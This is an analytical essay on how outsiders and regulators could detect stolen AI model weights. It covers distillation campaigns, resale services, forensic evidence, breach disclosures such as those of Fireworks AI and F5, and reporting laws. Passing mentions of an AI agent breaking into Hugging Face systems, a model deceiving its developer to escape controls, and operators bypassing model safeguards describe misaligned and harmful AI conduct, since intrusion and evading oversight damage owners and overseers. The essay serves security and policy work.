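Once a copy has left the developer's systems, outsiders can learn of the theft only if someone notices the copy in use. It might appear as a chatbot service under an unfamiliar name, an offer on a criminal market, a tool recovered from a cyberattack, or a sudden improvement in a rival's models. All of these have other explanations, and for a rival's sudden improvement the main one is distillation.

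### Services and offers for sale

Anyone can buy access to a suspicious service and ask it questions. The tests for related models might show that its answers match a known model's, but not where that model is running. The seller could be forwarding every question to the developer's own service and presenting the answers as coming from a different model.

Xanthorox, a service for criminals, worked much like this. Its sellers claimed it was an independent model, but according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Resale is also common outside the criminal world. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to Claude in bulk, including to customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

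A watermark alone wouldn't show whether a service is running a stolen copy of a model or reselling access to the original. If the developer typed in a secret passphrase that its model is trained to recognize, as Banerjee suggests, a reseller's service would react too, because the phrase would reach the real model. The developer would therefore also have to search its own logs for the phrase. If it's there, the service is a reseller. If not, the model is probably running somewhere else, though the host could be a cloud company that runs it legitimately and keeps separate logs.

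Outsiders can't search those logs, but they can watch for outages. A service that goes down whenever the developer's does is probably reselling access. One that still offers a private model after the developer has withdrawn it everywhere is much more suspicious.

An offer to sell the weights themselves on a criminal market may be a fraud, since the seller could have renamed a free model. A seller could provide a small piece of the file as proof, but only someone with the original could check it, so an outsider who obtained the piece would have to take it to the developer.

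### Tools recovered from an attack

In September 2025 Google found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that uses Google's Gemini model to write code. The malware runs this code on the victim's computer to download a second malicious program. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contacted Gemini's public interface.

A tool that relied on stolen weights would probably contact a server belonging to the attacker. Investigators might recover the server's address and some of the requests, but not the weights themselves, whereas they could recover the stolen tools that Buckeye reused. To tell whether the server was running stolen weights or a free open-weight model, they would need to seize it or collect enough of the model's answers to test.

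Google can also see when hackers use Gemini directly. It reports that UNC795, a group based in China, used the model several days a week for help with its code until Google disabled the group's accounts. A group that acquired a stolen model might stop appearing in Google's records, but so might one that switched to an open-weight model.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 three American developers disclosed attempts to copy their models' abilities through their own services. Anthropic gave the most detail, including a breakdown by company. It reported more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

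| Disclosed by | Accused | Scale | What gave the campaign away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Synchronized traffic and shared payment methods; request data led to specific researchers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Request data and infrastructure; the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans |
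| Google | No company named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Prompts tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a US House committee. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that the company had seen people use accounts linked to DeepSeek employees to get around its access restrictions, hiding the source of their requests through intermediaries. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

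The NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory on 8 September that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists what each company allegedly took. For example, Alibaba allegedly distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models, and Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

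None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. China's government rejected it the next day. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese companies. The spokesperson also objected to American developers' geographic restrictions but didn't address the fraudulent accounts.

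Outsiders can't check most of this because the developers hold the logs, and the developers have a commercial interest in the dispute. Several developers and three agencies describe similar methods, which makes the general account more believable. But the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' records, so their advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

### What the developers could see

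The developers could trace these campaigns because the questions left records of accounts, payments, network addresses and times of use that they could compare. A thief who runs the weights on a private machine leaves the developer no such records.

A thief also doesn't need some of the tricks that made the campaigns conspicuous. Developers usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so distillers try to coax out the full version. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A thief can read the full reasoning as the model produces it.

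Distillation can be hard to detect too. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that datasets for the early "fine-tuning" stage, where distillation helps most, usually contain around a million prompts. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated traffic. A million prompts spread evenly across 20,000 accounts would be 50 per account. A developer that finds no sign of distillation therefore can't assume none took place.

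### A sudden rise in ability: Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that ranked third on Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability. *Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the model cut the lead of the best American or closed models from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

The following week Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it, which would mean training on that model's answers rather than stealing its weights. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) quotes the complaint about "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

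Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture (DW, 2026). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" (TVB, *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model*).

Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to affect K3 much, and that distillation of any closed American model contributed only a little. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kratsios, because Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers and gained little from them. It could also have learned more from older models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the September advisory accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models for K3 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.

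In China's defense, its Ministry of Commerce complained that the accusers had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). A short interval is evidence against distillation from the newest American model, since the rival needs time to collect answers and train on them. But it is not evidence against the theft of weights, because a thief could take a model months before its release.

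Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might keep up by finding better methods, copying other companies' ideas, or training on their models' answers (distillation). Epoch AI thinks the first two help richer companies about as much as poorer ones. It tentatively guesses that distillation could reduce a tenfold disadvantage "several times" but not eliminate it. If distillation made training three times as efficient, for example, a gap of a little over threefold would remain.

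Stolen weights could in theory explain the rest, but so could computing power that outsiders don't know about. Just Security cites a senior US official who said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. According to the September advisory, DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million also left out the cost of distilled data, which makes it a misleading measure of the company's efficiency.

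Matching a rival's model within several months isn't suspicious in itself. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Competitors can learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

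### Working through one case

Suppose an American developer releases a model in March, and a foreign rival releases one in September that gives similar answers and gets similar test scores. The rival might have stolen the weights, distilled the model, used much of the same training data, built something similar independently, or done several of these at once.

A model's strengths and weaknesses are one clue to whether it was copied directly or distilled. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general, and notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often have trouble recalling facts. A direct copy of the weights should be about as good as the original at everything, including obscure subjects that distillation didn't cover. But a large distilled model with broad training of its own might have no obvious gaps either.

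A stolen copy of Claude could introduce itself as Claude, but so could a different model trained on Claude's answers. Lambert explains that models pick up such phrases from this kind of training, and the answers could have come from public websites.

The developer could also put a distinctive false detail in answers given only to suspected distillers. If the rival's model later repeated it, that would be strong evidence of distillation. The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers suspected distillers receive, but The Next Web objects that innocent customers would unknowingly get worse answers too.

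| Finding | What it favors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's weights match the developer's private weights | Stolen weights | The developer must take part in the comparison |
| The rival's model equals the original even in obscure subjects | Stolen weights, weakly | Extensive training could have the same result |
| The rival finished training before the American model was public | Stolen weights or independent work | The rival's dates may be hard to verify |
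| Coordinated accounts asked about the same abilities | Distillation | Doesn't show how much the answers helped |
| The model repeats a detail given only to suspected distillers | Distillation | A suspect may have passed the answers on |
| The model calls itself Claude | Distillation or shared training data | Consistent with stolen weights too |
| Both models repeat an error from a widely used public text | Shared training data | A distilled or stolen copy could repeat it too |
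| Earlier papers and training records show the design developing | Independent work | The rival may still have distilled in later stages |
| Similar test scores, a low price or a six-month delay | None of them | All four explanations predict these |

There is some evidence that Kimi K3 was developed independently. Its new method for handling long texts, Kimi Delta Attention, appeared in an earlier Moonshot paper and builds on published academic research, as Interconnects describes. K3 is therefore very unlikely to be a relabeled copy of an American model, but this evidence doesn't rule out distillation.

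How much a finding should change an investigator's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. If $T$ is stolen weights, $D$ is distillation and $E$ is the finding, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

Suppose an investigator initially thinks distillation is 50 times as likely as stolen weights. The rival's model is strong even in obscure subjects, which the investigator considers four times as likely if the weights were stolen than if the model was distilled. The odds of theft are now 4 to 50, or about a 7 percent chance if these are the only two possibilities. If the model also calls itself Claude, the odds don't change as long as that is equally likely in both cases.

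A match between the weights would raise the odds of theft much more. If the comparison detects a stolen copy 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches a distilled model one time in a million, the original odds of theft, 1 to 50, would rise to about 18,000 to 1 after a match.

The comparison would not expose a rival that had only used the stolen weights to train a new model. If the developer found no matching distillation campaign in its logs, that would be only weak evidence of theft, because a distiller can spread its questions thinly enough to escape notice.

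### Use inside an intelligence service

An intelligence service could use a stolen model to translate messages, summarize documents or look for software flaws without giving outsiders any of the model's output to test. Outsiders could then examine only the service's purchases, its computers and the results of its operations.

Purchasing records are a poor way to find a stolen model. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. A buyer can mention DeepSeek openly because its models are free to use, but would have little reason to name a stolen American model in a contract. Buying a few more servers would be consistent with using either model.

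The results of using a stolen model might be more noticeable. In February 2026 Google reported that it had not yet seen state hackers gain breakthrough abilities from AI. If one country's hackers suddenly began finding flaws that no open-weight model could find, investigators might suspect that they had a better model. But better human hackers, a capable model developed in secret, or undetected accounts on commercial services could also explain the change. And if open-weight models are only three to five months behind the leading models, a stolen model that was already offered to the public would stand out only briefly until free models caught up, though an unreleased one could stand out for longer.

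### Monitoring computing clusters

Governments could also monitor the computers that run AI models. They could track sales of advanced chips, require cloud companies to report large customers, look for data centers with unusual power use, or require chips to record what they do. These proposals are mostly meant to detect large training runs, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

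Running a stolen model takes far less. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and a 1-terabyte model quantized to half its size would fill less than half of that. The server draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few household ovens. An agency serving thousands of analysts would need more servers, but still a tiny part of a country's supply. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity.

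The United States sometimes claims to know who is using particular chips. DW reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had probably trained models on them in Thailand. Information like this can show that a company has more computing power than it admits. It doesn't show which weights are on the machines, and from outside, a cluster running a stolen model would look much like one running a free model of similar size.

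Chips that recorded the weights they ran would provide better evidence. If they recorded only a checksum of the file, a thief could avoid a match by changing a single weight. A record of sampled weights would be harder to evade, because an inspector could compare the samples with the developer's original even if the thief had quantized the model. But the chips' owner would have to accept the recorders and let inspectors read them. A government might require this of cloud companies in its own country and catch a commercial thief who rented their machines. A foreign intelligence service could use chips without recorders or refuse inspections.

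## What developers say and must report about stolen weights

An outsider who can't find a stolen copy has to rely on what the developer discloses. The developer may deny that a theft took place, report one confidentially to a regulator, or say nothing. A denial is only as reliable as the developer's search for evidence of theft. US state laws on frontier AI rarely require developers to report stolen weights.

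### Reading a denial

After an intrusion, a company often announces that it "found no evidence" that anyone took a certain kind of data. Because this describes only the result of a search, it is true if investigators read two years of complete logs and saw nothing suspicious, and also if the company deleted the logs before anyone looked. To judge the claim, an outsider needs to know which systems the company logged, how far back the logs went, who examined them and when.

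A model's weights are usually stored in several places, such as the training cluster, the servers that answer customers, the backups and perhaps a cloud provider's machines. Logs from the customer-facing servers can't show that someone copied a backup. How far back the logs go matters as much as which machines they cover. Mandiant found that many BRICKSTORM victims had already deleted the logs from when the intruders arrived.

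The developer's own staff know its systems best but may not want to find bad news. An outside firm has less to lose, but it sees only what the developer gives it. The findings also depend on what the investigators were looking for. A team hired to trace stolen passwords may never check the log of the weight storage, and could then truthfully report that it found no evidence of weight theft.

These factors multiply. Let $c$ be the chance that the thief used a route the developer logged, $r$ the chance that the logs from that time still exist, and $d$ the chance that investigators recognize a theft when they have its log in front of them. The sensitivity of the whole investigation is then

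$$s = c \times r \times d$$

Suppose the developer logged 80 percent of the routes by which the weights could be stolen, the surviving logs cover half the period of the intrusion, and investigators recognize 90 percent of the thefts that appear in those logs. The investigation would find 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36 percent of thefts. In the other 64 percent, the developer would truthfully announce that it had found no evidence. A skilled thief would be even less likely to be detected, because they would choose a route that nobody logged.

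A denial can also be worded so narrowly that it leaves a lot out. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of "tampering" with public models. Tampering means changing a file, so the statement doesn't rule out copying. That doesn't matter for public models, which anyone may download. But the statement doesn't cover private models, and Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data.

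A developer with good records could say much more. It might announce that it had logged every reading of the weight files since January 2025, that an outside firm had reviewed all those logs in October, and that the machines holding the 1-terabyte model had sent out only 40 gigabytes in that time. Even at a quarter of its original size, the model wouldn't fit in 40 gigabytes, so there would be reason to think that no complete copy left over the network. That is stronger evidence than the developer not having noticed a copy leaving.

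### Fireworks AI's two notices

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached settings for customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens that customers had stored there as secrets.

Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company had no evidence at that point of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the questions and answers passing through its service). The company had been investigating for three days.

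In its update of 9 November, Fireworks reported a much worse breach. It had by then brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and found that the intruder had reached account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach also exposed secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

The update also disclosed a second breach. On 23 October attackers breached an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program. Press reports disagree about what each breach exposed.

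| | Breach found on 6 October | Breach of 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Fireworks' internal credentials; the company hasn't explained how the intruder got them | An outside cloud provider |
| Exposed, according to Claims Journal | Account and billing data; for some accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Tens of thousands of files, some with customer data |
| Exposed, according to Greig | Account and billing data, and secrets | Internal data, billing records, datasets and other AI-related data |

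The first account comes from *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Its figure of tens of thousands of files came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. David, a security engineer who compared both notices, also describes the exposed weights before discussing the second breach. Greig places the datasets in the second breach.

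The difference affects how to read the first notice. If the intruder reached the incomplete models in the first breach, Fireworks had told its customers there was no evidence of an exposure that further investigation later found. If the weights were exposed only in the breach of 24 October, which came later, the 9 October notice could have been accurate. The first version seems more likely because two of the three accounts support it. Either way, a customer who relied on the October notice in mid-November would have been wrong about the risk.

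"Incomplete" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the intruder got only part of a weight file, which wouldn't run as a working model, or that the model was saved partway through training, in which case it might run well. Fireworks mainly hosts open-weight models, so the weights probably belonged to versions that customers had fine-tuned, and a thief could have downloaded the originals for free.

Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, received changing accounts from Fireworks over six days. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) recounts that Fireworks first contacted the company on 2 November about a small set of data, which turned out to contain only artificial test material. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data. On 8 November it supplied the final dataset, which included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI.

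Another customer, Uber, had alerts on the cloud storage it had built for its supplier, but they never went off. The intruder logged in with the supplier's valid credentials on 7 October, and Uber learned of it only when the supplier called two days later. On 8 October, Uber could have truthfully said that its monitoring showed nothing.

Fireworks attributes the activity to criminals who resell access to AI models, so the weights may not have been their main target. Outsiders learned from the company that the weights had been exposed. The company is still investigating and could find more.

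Fireworks also still reports no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its main services. 杨 notes that those services don't retain this data by default, which gives the claim some support beyond the logs because it leaves an intruder fewer stored conversations to steal. An intruder with enough access could still record new conversations as they pass through.

### Testing detection with mock thefts

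Outsiders can't repeat a developer's search, but independent testers can measure how well its monitoring works by staging thefts. A few executives approve the exercise without telling the security staff. The testers then try to smuggle out a dummy file with the same size and format as real weights, and record whether anyone notices. They use a dummy so that a mistake doesn't expose a real model.

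If the monitoring detects each theft with probability $p$, independently of the others, it will catch all of $n$ mock thefts with probability $p^n$. The lowest detection rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95 percent confidence, is the value for which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 thefts, this gives 0.86, so a developer that catches all 20 can claim a detection rate above about 86 percent. If it misses one, the limit falls to about 78 percent. To claim 95 percent, it would have to catch 59 in a row, and to claim 99 percent, it would need 299.

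The result applies only to thefts like those the testers staged. Suppose they tried four routes five times each: a fast network transfer, a slow one, a stolen backup and an employee with a portable drive. Catching all five attempts on one route would support only a claim that the detection rate for that route is at least about 55 percent. A real thief doesn't choose routes at random, so the lowest detection rate matters more than the average. The developer would also learn much less from repeating one method 20 times than from 20 different attempts.

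Slow theft is the hardest kind to test. To learn whether the developer would notice a transfer spread over 200 days, testers must either run the test for 200 days or feed the monitoring system simulated traffic, which may not resemble a real theft. They also can't use attack methods they don't know about, and a state may have several.

The developer should publish the score together with the number of false alarms from the same period. An alarm that rings every hour would count as catching all 20 thefts, but the staff would soon ignore it.

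Testers can check a denial more directly by staging a theft, keeping it secret, and asking investigators months later whether anyone took the file during that period. This tests the surviving logs and the people reading them as well as the alarms. If the investigators report no evidence of the staged theft, outsiders learn that the company's denials are weak evidence that no theft occurred.

### What the SL5 standard requires

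The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, has begun writing detailed requirements for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft. It mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

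Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines with no internet connection that run only software the developer has approved and signed. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

A limit of 10 kilobits per second, for example, would allow at most 39 gigabytes out a year. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 25 years, or about six if the thief first quantized it to a quarter of the size. A developer with such a limit could give a much stronger denial than "we found no evidence" by showing that there hadn't been enough time to steal the file over the network.

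This works only if the enclave's legitimate output is much smaller than the model, as the draft says. At about 4 bytes per token, 10 kilobits per second is roughly 300 tokens a second, shared by all users. That might be enough for a small research group but not for a popular chatbot. The draft's main example is a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives, which the developer must also track.

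Besides the limit, the draft calls for developers to account for the data that crosses the boundary, look for unusual traffic and search for information hidden in ordinary-looking files. They must continuously check that the AI chips are running approved software and keep the results in a tamper-evident log. Guards or other responders must react to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the protected material is stored. Visitors without the highest clearance need an escort who has it, and the developer must log the visitors' actions.

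The draft also requires "exfiltration tests", which would include mock thefts, but lets each organization decide how often to run them. A developer could comply by testing once a year.

The draft also has larger gaps. It has no section on audit logs, so it doesn't specify how long a developer must keep a record of who opened the weights, and it sets no figure for the outgoing data limit. The finished standard is supposed to build on existing government rules for high-security systems, which cover logging, but Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed mapping between the two to later versions.

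The developer's own security chief or site manager would certify that its buildings comply, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An outsider who is told "we meet SL5" should therefore ask for the data limit, the log retention period and the results of the latest tests.

### California: theft counts only if someone is hurt

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

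That condition was added late. In July 2025 the bill still covered any unauthorized access to the weights, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By the time of a later California Assembly analysis, the bill had a limit based on the theft's results.

The change exempts nearly every theft that a regulator might want to hear about early. If a developer discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model the day before, it would not have to report the theft. The duty would begin only if the developer learned that the theft had led to someone's injury. If the thief secretly used the model to help design a weapon, the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

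The law's other triggers don't fill the gap. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does something like carry out a cyberattack on its own. Copying a model worth more than $1 billion doesn't meet this definition, because the model itself hasn't done anything. A model that deceived its developer to escape its controls could trigger the law without any injury, if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

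A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the names removed.

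### New York, the EU and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the requirement that a theft of weights cause death or injury.

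New York's deadline is shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition keeps a company from delaying its report by putting off a formal determination. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the state's disclosure law. The office will publish its first anonymized summary in 2028. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the penalty for a missed report is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The larger developers the law covers have annual revenues above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

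The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes much closer to covering theft itself. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models, specifically including the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody is hurt. They must send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of the breach. The code doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

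Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when it came out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign. It defines these incidents by their harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and doesn't mention stolen weights.

No US federal law specifically requires developers to report stolen weights. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Both state laws allow a developer to follow a federal reporting requirement instead of the state's, if the state agency has approved it as equivalent or stricter. A federal law that copied the states' injury condition would add little to what regulators learn about theft.

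An older federal rule can make a theft public. Companies whose shares trade on American stock exchanges must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Privately held developers don't have this duty.

| Rule | When stolen weights count | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? |
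|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if the theft causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Only through anonymized annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Only through anonymized annual summaries, from 2028 |
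| EU Code of Practice | Serious breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days from awareness | AI Office | Not required |
| SEC rule | If material to investors | 4 business days from deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Yes, but the US attorney general can allow a delay |

Suppose a developer learns on Monday, 1 March 2027 that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model, and nobody has been hurt. It doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York. If it signed the EU code, it must inform the AI Office by 6 March, but the public needn't hear about it. If its shares are publicly traded and it decides on 1 March that the theft is material, it must tell investors by Friday, 5 March. A private company that hasn't signed the code could lawfully tell none of these authorities.

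Personal data receives more protection than model weights because state breach laws protect people whose information a company has lost, and weights aren't anyone's personal information. Uber had to notify state attorneys general after the October breach because the intruder had read driver's license data.

### Duties that begin with awareness

All these deadlines begin when the company discovers, determines or becomes aware of something. A developer that never notices a theft has nothing to report, so a regulator can't tell from the lack of a report whether a theft went unnoticed or never happened. The annual summaries have the same limitation. If California's first one lists no weight thefts, it could mean that none occurred, that none were found, or that none hurt anyone.

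A reporting duty might even discourage developers from looking. Let $q$ be the probability that better monitoring would uncover a theft this year, $B$ the benefit to the developer of finding out, $R$ the cost of having to report it, and $C$ the cost of the monitoring. Looking pays only if

$$q\,(B - R) > C$$

Suppose $q$ is 5 percent, finding a theft is worth $100 million because the developer can protect its next model, and the monitoring costs $2 million. With no duty to report, the expected benefit is $5 million and the developer should pay for the monitoring. If the developer must report a theft, and doing so would cost it $70 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the expected benefit falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the monitoring costs.

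The same calculation is one argument for keeping reports confidential. If the report goes only to a regulator and costs the developer $10 million, the expected benefit of looking is $4.5 million, so the developer still has good reason to look. The regulator would then learn more, but customers and journalists would remain uninformed.

Another reply is that a developer can't count on remaining unaware of a theft. Outside organizations told the victims about roughly a third of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Members of the public can report incidents to the California and New York offices, and California also accepts reports from employees. A company that chose not to look could learn about the theft from the police, and it would then have less time to prepare and more questions to answer.

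Regulators can also require developers to look for theft. Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights. Developers can leave out details that would help attackers, but they must explain the omission and keep the full version for five years. The EU code's security measures for signatories include intrusion detection and outside testing. These duties apply before any theft, so a developer couldn't escape them by turning off its logs. However, neither state law specifies how long a developer must keep its logs or how many mock thefts it should catch.

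The states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, though they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that announced "no evidence of theft" without looking for any might struggle to show that it acted reasonably. But a regulator would first have to find out that the developer hadn't looked, then argue that a statement about theft was also about catastrophic risk.

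The concern that a duty to report thefts will discourage developers from looking for them is stronger in the EU than in California and New York. In those two states, discovering a theft rarely triggers a duty to report, so the duty is unlikely to discourage developers from looking. The EU code does require developers to report a theft they discover, so confidentiality and required monitoring are useful there to counter the disincentive.

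Regular reports would avoid much of the problem, because they don't depend on an incident. Large developers already have to send both states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A regulator could ask them to add a page on the weights, listing which systems they logged, how far back the logs go, and how many mock thefts they caught. That page would reveal poor monitoring even if the developer had never noticed a theft.

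### F5: silence after discovery

The law may let a company stay silent about a theft it knows about. F5 makes equipment and software that companies and governments use to manage network traffic to their applications. On 9 August 2025 it learned that hackers working for a state had broken into its systems. They had kept their access for a long time and downloaded files, including some of the source code for its main product, BIG-IP, and information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed.

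F5 told the public on 15 October, 67 days later. The company said in its SEC filing that the US Department of Justice had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. The SEC's rule allows a delay when the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The four-day deadline also starts only when a company decides that an incident is material, so time can pass after discovery before the company needs permission to wait.

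The delay was defensible because an earlier announcement might have alerted other attackers to the flaws in F5's products before customers could protect themselves. F5 released many software fixes on the day of the announcement, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to update their F5 products.

F5's delay in disclosing the theft hurt outsiders, who had no way to know they should be worried. A customer who checked the company's public filings on 1 October would have found no mention of the theft, although F5 had known for more than seven weeks.

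F5 also said in its announcement that it had found no evidence that the intruders had altered its source code or its process for building software, and that two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had reviewed this and supported the conclusion. This is better than an unsupported denial because F5 named the reviewers and what they had examined. However, the denial concerned tampering, and F5 confirmed that the intruders had copied the files.

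A developer whose weights were stolen might have even more reason to ask for a delay. It can't release a fix that disables the stolen copy, and investigators may want to watch the intruder or protect the source who told them about the theft. If the attorney general agreed, a publicly traded developer could know for months that a foreign state had its best model without telling its customers or investors.

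## How much can be concluded when nothing is seen

A developer may not notice that its weights were stolen, or may lawfully keep the theft quiet, so a year can pass without outsiders hearing of a theft that happened. How much a year without reports should reassure them depends on how likely a theft was beforehand and how likely they were to hear of one.

### Updating on a quiet year

Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance of a theft before anyone looks for evidence, and $d$ the sensitivity, the chance that outsiders notice a theft that has happened. If outsiders never report a theft that didn't happen, the chance of a theft after a quiet year is

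$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of having its weights leaked or stolen, and that outsiders would notice 99 percent of public leaks but only 5 percent of covert thefts. Over 1,000 such years, the weights would be leaked or stolen in about 100.

If model weights were compromised in 100 out of 1,000 years, and every compromise were a public leak, outsiders would notice 99 of them. Only one of the other 901 years would contain a leak, so seeing nothing in a given year lowers the chance of a leak that year from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. If every compromise were a covert theft, outsiders would notice five. Of the 995 years in which they saw nothing, 95 would contain a theft, so the chance of a theft in such a year would still be about 9.5 percent.

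Waiting longer doesn't help much. After ten years with no sign of theft, the chance of at least one covert theft during that time would be about 63 percent, compared with 65 percent if nobody had been looking.

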